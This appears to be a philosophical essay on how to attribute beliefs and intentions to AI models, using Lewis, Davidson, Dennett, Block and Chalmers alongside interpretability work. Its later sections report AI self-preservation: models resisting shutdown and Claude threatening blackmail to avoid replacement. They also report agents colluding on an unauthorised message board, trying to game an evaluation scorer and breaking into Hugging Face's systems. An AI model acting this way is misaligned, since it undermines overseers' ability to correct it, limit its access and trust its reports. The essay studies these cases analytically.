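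The most direct evidence of what such a word means is how the model uses it. If "watchers" keeps appearing where a person would write "the people checking my work", and the reasoning that follows makes sense on that reading, it probably refers to evaluators. A passage that strings several of these words together is harder to interpret, because it may fit many readings or none. One way to test a reading is to replace the word in the trace with the proposed synonym and let the model continue. If the continuation stays much the same, that supports the reading, but only if putting an unrelated word in the same place changes the continuation. Otherwise, the word may have had no effect on what the model wrote next.

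Someone with the weights could also compare activations. If the features that are active at "watchers" are also active at "evaluators" in ordinary text, and suppressing them changes how the model responds to being tested, there is good reason to think the two words have a similar role. This would be stronger evidence than the surrounding text alone. But researchers label those features in ordinary English, so they would still be translating the strange word into familiar ones. Tools that turn activations into sentences, like the one Anthropic used on Mythos 5, can also produce made-up details.

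Some of these words may have no meaning. Training could have made a word more frequent just because it often appeared in traces that led to good answers. The word might then have no effect, or it might affect the model's later steps without standing for anything.

If "watchers" does refer to evaluators, the model may be stretching the English word or may have coined a new one with the same spelling, like the name of Kripke's aardvark. When a person uses a word in a new way, other speakers help to decide which has happened by adopting the use or correcting it. A model writing a reasoning trace usually gets no such response. Whether "watchers" refers to evaluators still matters to an auditor, because a remark about evaluators, unlike one about onlookers in an imagined scene, is evidence that the model suspected a test.

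## Working out beliefs and desires from physical and computational facts

When we say that a model suspected it was being tested, we attribute a belief to it. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked what could make such a claim true of a man called Karl, given only the physical facts about him. These facts include the masses and charges of his particles, the light and sound that reach him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Lewis wanted to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts.

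Lewis's physical facts include history, so they go beyond the internal facts. He imagined a "mighty knower" only to dramatise the question of what the physical facts determine, and was not asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes. He assumed, without argument, that two Karls alike in every physical respect could not differ in their attitudes.

None of the physical facts is stated in terms of belief, so the knower could predict Karl's movements for years without attributing any beliefs or desires to him. To work out what he believes and desires, the knower needs principles that connect these attitudes with evidence, movement and speech. Lewis listed six, taken from the common-sense theory of persons that everybody uses.

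| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
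| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His attitudes stay the same whether we describe them in his language or in ours |

Lewis preferred to work out the attitudes first, from Karl's evidence and movements, using charity and rationalisation. The knower then looks for meanings that make Karl a mostly truthful speaker, and finally describes Karl's attitudes in Karl's own words.

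### Two readings of one choice

Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it is a nuisance, which we can count as a loss of 1. On one reading, he thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, and getting wet would be a loss of 5. On another, he thinks the chance is only 0.2 but hates getting wet, which would be a loss of 20. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is the same:

0.8 × 5 = 4

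0.2 × 20 = 4

Both readings make it rational to take the umbrella, and both predict that he would leave it behind if the loss from carrying it rose above 4. Nobody could tell the readings apart by watching what he does with umbrellas.

A bet can distinguish them. While Karl is carrying his umbrella, someone offers him a ticket that costs 5 coins and pays 10 if it rains. If he thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, the ticket is worth 8 coins to him and he should buy it. If he thinks the chance is 0.2, it is worth only 2 and he should refuse. Suppose he buys it.

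Karl could still have bought the ticket while giving rain a probability of 0.2, if every gain or loss matters to him four times as much when it rains and a quarter as much when it doesn't. The ticket's prize is then worth 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8, and its price costs him 5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 5. These are the same values as before, and the two readings also predict the same choices in every other case that depends on the rain.

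Looking inside Karl does not rule out this rival reading. An investigator might find a state that gets stronger as the sky darkens and makes him readier both to carry an umbrella and to buy the ticket. She could naturally call this state his expectation of rain, but she would still have to decide which chance of rain each strength of it stands for. If darker clouds raise the chance he gives to rain from 0.8 to 0.9 on the ordinary reading, they raise it from 0.2 to 0.36 on the rival reading, and the two readings again predict the same choices.

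Charity favours the ordinary reading once the knower considers Karl's past. If Karl has seen many mornings like this one, and it rained on four out of five, then in his place we would expect rain. We also wouldn't value a coin sixteen times as much on a wet day as on a dry one. But the rainfall record is an external fact, and charity is not a fact about Karl.

### Whose standards?

Under the principle of charity, we interpret Karl by comparing him with "us", which seems to make his beliefs depend on who is interpreting him. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But interpreters who valued coins more on wet days would be led by charity to favour the rival reading. Lewis could answer that they would not be talking about what we call belief, because he thought the common-sense principles define the word.

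He also proposed a less demanding kind of charity. It requires only that a single way of learning from evidence would lead from our lives to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's life to roughly his, and that a single set of basic values would do the same for desires. The knower can then attribute to Karl mistakes that his evidence made reasonable. On this view, Karl has the beliefs that the best interpretation by our standards would credit him with, and whether he meets those standards does not depend on us or on anyone actually interpreting him.

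Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made Karl's attitudes depend on other people in a different way. He described a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17. One calculator has a manufacturing defect that changes the state's effects. Examined alone, this calculator gives no reason to interpret the state this way, but Lewis thought that the state still has that meaning because it does in calculators of this kind. Similarly, Karl's state might count as a desire for fame because of the role it normally plays in human beings, even if it plays a different role in him.

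If Lewis is right, the internal facts about one machine may not settle what its states are. If an engineer built a single calculator to a new design that happened to match the defective 58C in every detail, the same state could mean something different in the new calculator than in the 58C. It is also unclear whether the relevant kind for a retrained language model is all models with its architecture or only copies with its weights. Lewis accepted that when different choices of kind lead to conflicting attitudes, the attitudes are indeterminate.

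### Translation and interpretation from behaviour

W. V. O. Quine had earlier reached a more sceptical conclusion from less evidence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator then asks "Gavagai?" when rabbits or owls are in view, and the speaker agrees only when there is a rabbit. "Rabbit" fits all these responses, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. If she asks whether this is the same gavagai as before, she has to translate "same" too, and can adjust that translation to fit either reading of "gavagai". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

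Quine allowed only observable behaviour as evidence for translation because he thought there was nothing more to linguistic meaning. Someone studying a neural network has much more evidence, and might find one state that responds to whole animals and another that responds to ears and tails. That would be a good reason to translate a word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit parts", but only if she could already say that the states represent animals and parts. Working out what the states represent raises the same problem as working out what the word means.

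Donald Davidson began with the sentences a speaker holds true. A person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, and at first the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed that the interpreter start by assuming that the speaker mostly agrees with him about what both can observe. If she says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, he can take the words to mean that it is raining.

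This assumption does not always lead to a single interpretation. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that she correctly believes emeralds are green and uses "blue" to mean green, or that she uses "blue" to mean blue and is wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought either choice was acceptable as long as the interpreter kept to it throughout. Evidence about which lights make her say "blue" would fit both interpretations, so it would not decide between them.

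The reference of single words is even less constrained. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, sets out a general method for changing what words refer to. It pairs every object with a different one, then reinterprets each name to refer to the partner of its usual bearer and each predicate to apply to the partners of the things it usually applies to. "Aristotle" might then refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri, yet every simple sentence would be true in the same circumstances as before. Davidson considered the choice between such interpretations as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

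Lewis accepted some indeterminacy as well. He agreed that the meanings of whole sentences do not fix the meanings of their parts. He also thought that when no interpretation meets all the principles perfectly, several compromises might be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could meet every principle perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, and it lets him answer any counterexample by saying that a principle is missing. The rival reading of Karl's umbrella makes this answer attractive, since few people would give up the claim that he expects rain, but its appeal is not evidence that the missing principles exist.

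How an interpreter has to proceed also doesn't settle what belief is. Some philosophers read Davidson as holding that believing something consists in being interpretable as believing it. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis argues that Davidson never supports this view, because what he says about interpretation already assumes it, though Ellis does not claim that the view is false. Someone could agree that interpreters must assume a speaker is mostly rational and still hold that her beliefs are internal states that might not fit the best interpretation.

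### Patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

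In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains why such predictions are more than a convenient fiction. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

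Dennett's more ambitious example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. In principle, one could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. A person who saw only the cells would have to calculate a few hundred thousand generations to predict what came next, whereas someone who recognised the chess could look for White's best move. Dennett thinks that attributing beliefs to people gives us a similar advantage in predicting what they will do.

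But two people may both interpret someone well and still find different patterns in her behaviour. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make opposite predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett says that if neither can improve his interpretation by studying these failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes. Here he disagrees with Davidson, whose comparison with temperature scales applies only to interpretations that agree about everything important.

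Dennett concedes that a close look inside Ella just before she acts would show what she was about to do. An investigator with all the internal facts could presumably have predicted it much earlier. But the investigator would be predicting Ella's movements from physical detail, including those that Brown or Jones gets wrong, and could do this without learning which of them had described her beliefs correctly. A critic would conclude instead that both had only approximated Ella's beliefs, and that the investigator could use the internal facts to correct their descriptions. Jerry Fodor would agree, because he thought that beliefs correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly pattern of behaviour even if none of them has that order itself.

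### The machine with stored replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour, yet one could fail to be intelligent because of how it processes information. He therefore rejects the idea that a system's internal workings don't matter so long as its behaviour is the same, which would follow if belief were only a matter of patterns in behaviour.

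His best-known example is a machine for typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time, say an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could discuss the weather or console someone after a funeral. But it only matches strings of letters and copies out the next one, and most people who learn this no longer think it understands anything.

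Nobody could build such a machine. Even with only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, thirty turns would produce 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Followers of Dennett can reply that an impossible machine is a poor test of a concept people use to predict real things. The difficulty remains, though, because their claim is about what believing is, and the machine is impossible only because there isn't enough room to store the conversations.

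A better reply is that the machine behaves like a person only within limits. Its list of replies runs out after an hour, and it can't walk to the window to check the weather. Block can give it a longer list and a body with stored movements, but the machine would still have limits. His opponents may then say that a person's dispositions have no such fixed end. But people die too, and we still attribute beliefs to a person with an hour to live.

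Davidson would instead exclude the machine because of its history and surroundings, so its internal processing still wouldn't matter. He held that the most basic beliefs are about the things that cause them, and no rabbit ever caused the machine to say "rabbit" in the way that rabbits cause people to say it. Lewis can appeal to internal processing, because his physical facts include it and because he thought the best scheme should identify attitudes with physical states that have the right causal role. One state in Karl might make him carry an umbrella, close the windows and warn a neighbour. The machine has only its place in a list, which doesn't have effects of that kind.

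Some interpretationists accept that the machine has beliefs. That is consistent, but it means rejecting the ordinary view that someone who recites memorised answers in an examination may not believe or even understand them. Block's case is therefore strong evidence that some kinds of processing rule out belief, whatever the behaviour. It does not show which kinds are sufficient for belief, or that language models are lookup tables. The network that learned to add modulo 113 began with something like a table and ended with a procedure, and its developers could tell the two apart by examining its weights.

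### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes to do for AI systems what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. He calls the method computational interpretation. An interpreter uses the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment to work out its propositional attitudes. Lewis said his problem wasn't a real-life task, but Chalmers thinks it is closer to being one for neural networks, because researchers have such good access to them.

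Chalmers's concrete goal is thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes countless others, such as that either the first thing is true or pigs can fly. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that matter most. An ideal log would also show which attitudes were the system's reasons for others.

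Existing methods supply parts of such a log. A list of active concepts is the easiest to produce, but it leaves out how the concepts combine. If the features for "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "France" are all active, the list does not show who lives where. In 2024 Feng and colleagues used separate probes to find names and countries, and a further probe to find which activations the network had bound together, such as those for Greg and Italy. This let them read off whole propositions, but only for the few kinds of fact they had planned for.

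A model's internal state should have different effects depending on whether the model believes that Greg lives in Italy, wants this to be true or supposes it for the sake of argument. If the model believes that Greg lives in Italy, it should use that claim in answering any question about him. If it has only supposed this, it should stop using the claim when the supposition ends. If it wants Greg to live in Italy, it should look for ways to get him there. An investigator can test for these effects by intervening on the state. But the tests assume that beliefs and desires lead to action roughly as they do in people, which is Lewis's rationalisation principle again. Chalmers thinks we can expect AI systems to meet some version of this principle, because it is part of what believing and desiring are.

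Interventions have so far produced mixed results. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to activations in one of its middle layers. After they edited that layer, the model said the tower was in Rome and advised people to travel there to see it. This looks like a changed belief, because the effects spread to related answers. But Chalmers notes that the change often worked in only one direction. When asked which tower Rome has, the model did not mention the Eiffel Tower, though a person who believed the tower had moved would be expected to.

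A log also cannot simply be a copy of the reasoning that a model writes out. Chalmers cites experiments from 2023 in which models' explanations of why they had given an answer were often wrong. Even accurate written reasoning can leave out important steps.

### Truth probes

The most common attempts to find a belief-like attitude inside a network use truth probes, which sort statements into true and false. Much of this work began in 2022, when Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to train one without any labels. They turned each question into two opposite statements and looked for a direction in the activations that would assign them probabilities p and q. Since exactly one of the statements should be true, they chose the direction that made this quantity as small as possible:

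(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell, who did use labelled statements, reported accuracies from 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

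But the formula reaches zero for any property that exactly one statement in each pair has, whether or not that property is truth. Later in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, and found that the method often learned to sort the questions by that word. Labels prevent this failure, but the objection that Levinstein and Herrmann supported with the negated statements applies to labelled probes too. Such a probe might, for example, detect what is widely believed instead of what is true. Researchers can test for this with popular misconceptions, but they can only rule out alternatives that somebody has thought of.

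A powerful probe can also detect a property by using knowledge that isn't in the system being probed. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German looking into the brain of someone who doesn't. From the brain's responses to letters, the mind-reader could work out exactly when the person was looking at a German verb, even though the person doesn't know what German verbs look like. This is another reason to prefer simple probes and to check their results with interventions.

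In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. Accuracy requires it to be mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. Coherence requires it to respect logic, so it should not rate "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" as more probable than "Paris is in France". Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so a probe that succeeds on geography but fails on arithmetic has not found such a representation. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output.

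These standards resemble Lewis's principles, applied to an internal state instead of a whole person. Accuracy and coherence are forms of charity, and use corresponds to rationalisation. Applying them also requires some of the same external facts. An investigator who knows what the statements mean can check coherence and use from the weights, but to check accuracy she also has to know whether Paris is in France.

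*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) shows why a single score for truth is not enough. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on three new sets of statements, including some that the models could not have learned were true or false. They found that the signal for falsehood was not always the reverse of the signal for truth, and that the models had a separate signal for the statements they could not have learned about. A probe that has to choose between "true" and "false" would report a belief about those statements even though the model may have none.

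In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model believes a false claim that researchers have implanted. They tested whether the claim affected estimates several steps of reasoning away, whether the model maintained it when challenged directly, and whether probes showed that the model represented it like real knowledge. Editing particular weights, as Meng and colleagues had done, did not implant claims deeply. Training the model on many artificial documents that took the claim for granted often did, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. These tests together are better evidence of belief than a truth probe alone, because they examine both the model's internal state and how the model uses it.

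Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show that belief and desire can still be hard to separate. Mythos 5 may have believed its targets were simulated and would have stopped if it had thought otherwise, or it may have cared little whether they were real. In the reruns, signs of a real network made the model mention far more often that the network might be real, but hardly changed how often it acted outside the exercise. This counts against the first reading, much as Karl's buying the ticket counted against one explanation of his umbrella. It isn't decisive, because a model can mention a possibility without believing it, and Mythos 5 did change its plan when the researchers told it outright that the host was live.

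### Whether language models have beliefs at all

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein divide this question into two. They argue that language models have internal representations according to most of the leading theories of content, but that to have beliefs and desires, a model must also have stable dispositions to act on them. They looked for such dispositions under both interpretationism and the rival view that attitudes are internal representations with the right effects. They found some evidence, particularly from models playing games against other players, but concluded that it was not enough to decide the matter. Models now act as agents over long tasks, so interpreters have far more behaviour to work with, though the reruns of Anthropic's models show how much that behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

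Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that people should not describe language models as having beliefs. In his view, a bare model estimates which words are likely to follow others, whereas a believer must be able to check a belief against the world and revise it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that predicting words well can require a model to represent what the words are about. Shanahan's requirement that a believer can check its beliefs is harder to dismiss, but it counts much less clearly against a system that can search for evidence and run tests than against the bare models he had in mind.

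Chalmers suggests that people who don't want to wait for an answer talk about generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Generalised attitudes are enough for many predictions and avoid the dispute over the word "belief". But a log of them would not show whether the system believed anything in the ordinary sense, which may matter to people who ask whether it is to blame for what it did.

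Another objection is that models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that people are often wrong too. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that suggests a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it may be making a different judgement each time, with no lasting belief for a log to record.

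## What would show that a system intends something

Even a complete log of a system's beliefs and desires would not be enough to show what it intends. A guest can want to leave a party and believe that the back door is open without intending to leave. People intend to do something when they have settled on doing it, and they intend an outcome when they act in order to bring it about.

Suppose a language model running as an agent deletes a log file. The disk is nearly full, so deleting the file frees some space, but the file also contains the only record of a mistake the agent made an hour earlier. The developers want to know whether the agent meant to hide the mistake. They have the weights and every activation, and they can rerun the agent as often as they like, but they first have to decide what would count as meaning to hide it.

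### Three accounts of intention

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe describes a man who is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house will die if they keep drinking from it. The man is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. Anscombe treats these as four descriptions of one action. The man is also casting a shadow on a rockery, but not intentionally.

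For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a household's cistern. If he says he is working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household, his answers show that the first two actions are means to the third. If he doesn't know about the poison, the question of why he is poisoning them doesn't apply. In another version, he knows about the poison but is doing his usual job and only wants his pay, and Anscombe says he isn't poisoning them intentionally.

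Developers who followed Anscombe would ask the agent why it deleted the file, then check whether its answer fits what else it did, such as how it chose the file. People can normally say what they are doing without observing themselves, so their answers are evidence of what they intend. A model's answer is weaker evidence, because models often explain their own outputs wrongly.

Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, an agent may represent that deleting a file would hide its mistake and still delete the file only to free space. Davidson thought that an agent acts for a reason if the belief and desire that make up the reason cause the action.

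But not every such cause makes an action intentional. In an example Davidson published ten years later, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought makes him so nervous that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

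Developers who followed Davidson would look inside the agent to find out which of the two reasons produced the command, a task well suited to interpretability research. They would also need to know what counts as the right way for a reason to produce an action in a network.

In Michael Bratman's 1987 account, intentions are commitments that people use to organise their plans, and they concern the future more than the moment of action. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday stops debating whether to go, works out how to reach the airport and turns down a dinner on Friday night. Bratman contrasts two bomber pilots who both expect to kill civilians. One bombs a town to terrorise the enemy by killing civilians, and the other bombs a munitions factory knowing that people nearby will die. Only the first intends the deaths. If the civilians moved away, he would have to find them, whereas the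 second would bomb the factory as planned.

On this account, an agent that meant to hide its mistake should also look for other copies of the record and leave the mistake out of its final report. An agent that only needed space should accept deleting some other large file instead. To tell these apart, the developers would have to follow the agent over time, and perhaps read more than its activations. Chalmers suggests that a network encodes the attitudes active at a given moment in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights. An agent's plan for next Tuesday may be in neither, because the agent may have written it in a notes file.

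The same act can count as intentional under one account but not another. An agent that deleted the file on impulse might have acted for a reason, as Davidson requires, without having planned to.

### An intention to play chess

In section 337 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that an intention is embedded in its situation, including human customs and institutions. If the technique of playing chess did not exist, nobody could intend to play chess. A person could still intend to push a piece of carved wood across a board, but nothing in her mind could make this an intention to castle.

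Wittgenstein's point can allow for new games if it doesn't require a separate custom for each. One objection is that the inventor of chess presumably intended to play it before there was any custom of playing it. But an inventor who had grown up with other games would already know what it is to lay down rules and follow them.

Intentions depend on institutions to different degrees. The intention to free some disk space depends on them very little, but the intention to hide a mistake from the auditors makes sense only where some people check the work of others. Those auditors don't have to exist wherever the agent is running, though. Suppose one copy of the agent works for a company with auditors, while another goes through the same states in a simulation that nobody will ever examine. It is natural to say that both copies intend to deceive whoever checks their work, just as someone can try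 to lie to a friend after the phone line has gone dead. Their surroundings determine whether there is anyone to deceive, but the intention may be the same. Wittgenstein's remark is more relevant to where an agent could have got the idea of an auditor, and a language model got it from the writing of people who have auditors.

### A formal definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for artificial agents in much the same way as the test for the two pilots. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

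In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 6 and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 10 − 6 = 4, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were certain to receive the payment anyway, he would leave the garage alone, because that would give him 10 instead of 4, so he intends to collect the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

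The full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do. An agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y in circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y in W fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. E[U] is the agent's expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Fixing both the payment and the car would also make it at least as good for Bob to leave the garage alone, but the payment is enough, so the car drops out.

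The definition allows for several reasons at once. If Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and would not give if any of these reasons were missing, she intends all three. The definition also covers means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee may have to stop people from switching it off before it is done. If it were certain to stay on, it could skip that step, so it intends to avoid being switched off, even if its only goal is to deliver the coffee.

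To apply this definition, one needs the agent's utilities, its options and a causal model of what it believes about the world. These are largely what Lewis's knower was trying to work out for Karl, so the definition cannot replace interpretation. One also has to know which of the agent's movements are decisions. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Under the definition, Louis did not intend this killing, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber, however, knows what will happen if he loosens his hold, so the definition excludes his case only if whoever applies it has already decided that the loosening was not a choice.

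Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or utilities. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

In one test case, a video-game agent learned to play on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so a goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

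The test also worked fairly well on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to call for help.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised this all along and given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would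 have to know what the model represented the first time, which its activations could help to show.

### Models that avoid shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, first reported experiments similar to the coffee robot example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the set-up. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models had to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message told them that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

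An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

These results could mean that the models wanted to survive, or that they wanted to finish the maths and did not know which instruction came first. A team at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations in a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the command that would shut it down. With the basic instructions, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it in advance that it should accept a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the team also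 told it that this took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied every time. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model made no difference. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

The team then asked the models to shut down only after they had handed in their answers, and all three models always complied. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, because it guarantees one of the outcomes the models might have been aiming for, finishing the task. Once the maths was finished, the models no longer needed to stay on for the task, but if they valued survival for itself, they had as much reason to stay on as before. The result isn't conclusive, because the models could have had a mild wish to survive that was outweighed by a clear instruction. Thorstad makes a similar point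 about his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when he asks.

The follow-up therefore counts strongly against a powerful drive to survive in this setting, but it doesn't show that the models never intended to avoid shutdown. If a model disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish the maths, it intended to avoid shutdown in the same way as the coffee robot. In about a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the basic instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In those runs, it may have got round the shutdown intentionally under the description "solving the puzzle", but not under the description "escaping human control".

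Avoiding shutdown can also be a general tendency among agents that don't value survival. Thorstad describes a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. It covers agents that meet six conditions, including that they don't care for its own sake whether they have tampered with a shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what will happen after a shutdown, it will press the button itself. The theorem applies whatever the agent's goals are, but it doesn't show how many real systems meet the conditions.

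Unclear instructions are a less satisfying explanation of another 2025 experiment. Aengus Lynch and colleagues let Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models the team tested still used blackmail when they had no stated goal and their replacement shared their aims. The team suspected a mixture of causes, including a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

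The difference matters to developers because they can change the instructions if a model resists shutdown only to complete an assigned task, but clearer instructions may not be enough if the model has an aim of its own that persists across situations. Thorstad also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the Palisade experiment, because it used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

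### The motive for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

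The first explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a benchmark. But Shivam reports that METR's investigators later found that the agents had first been looking for ways around the evaluation's automated scorer. Many believed that their tasks were impossible and tried to make the scorer accept invalid solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) likewise describes the intrusion as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system, and mentions that some of the problems really were impossible.

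In Anscombe's terms, the action has the same last description in both explanations, passing the test, but a step in between differs. The agents broke in to get the answers according to the first explanation, and to learn how the scorer worked according to the second. This affects what a developer should do, because locking the solutions away more securely would help in the first case, but agents with the second motive would have had a reason to break in even with no solutions to steal.

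METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew its evidence largely from what the agents had written. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, did not have time to read all the material by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the intrusion. They did not notice it lying, but Mother Jones quotes their warning that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred." In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI had also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of an episode that lasted about two months.

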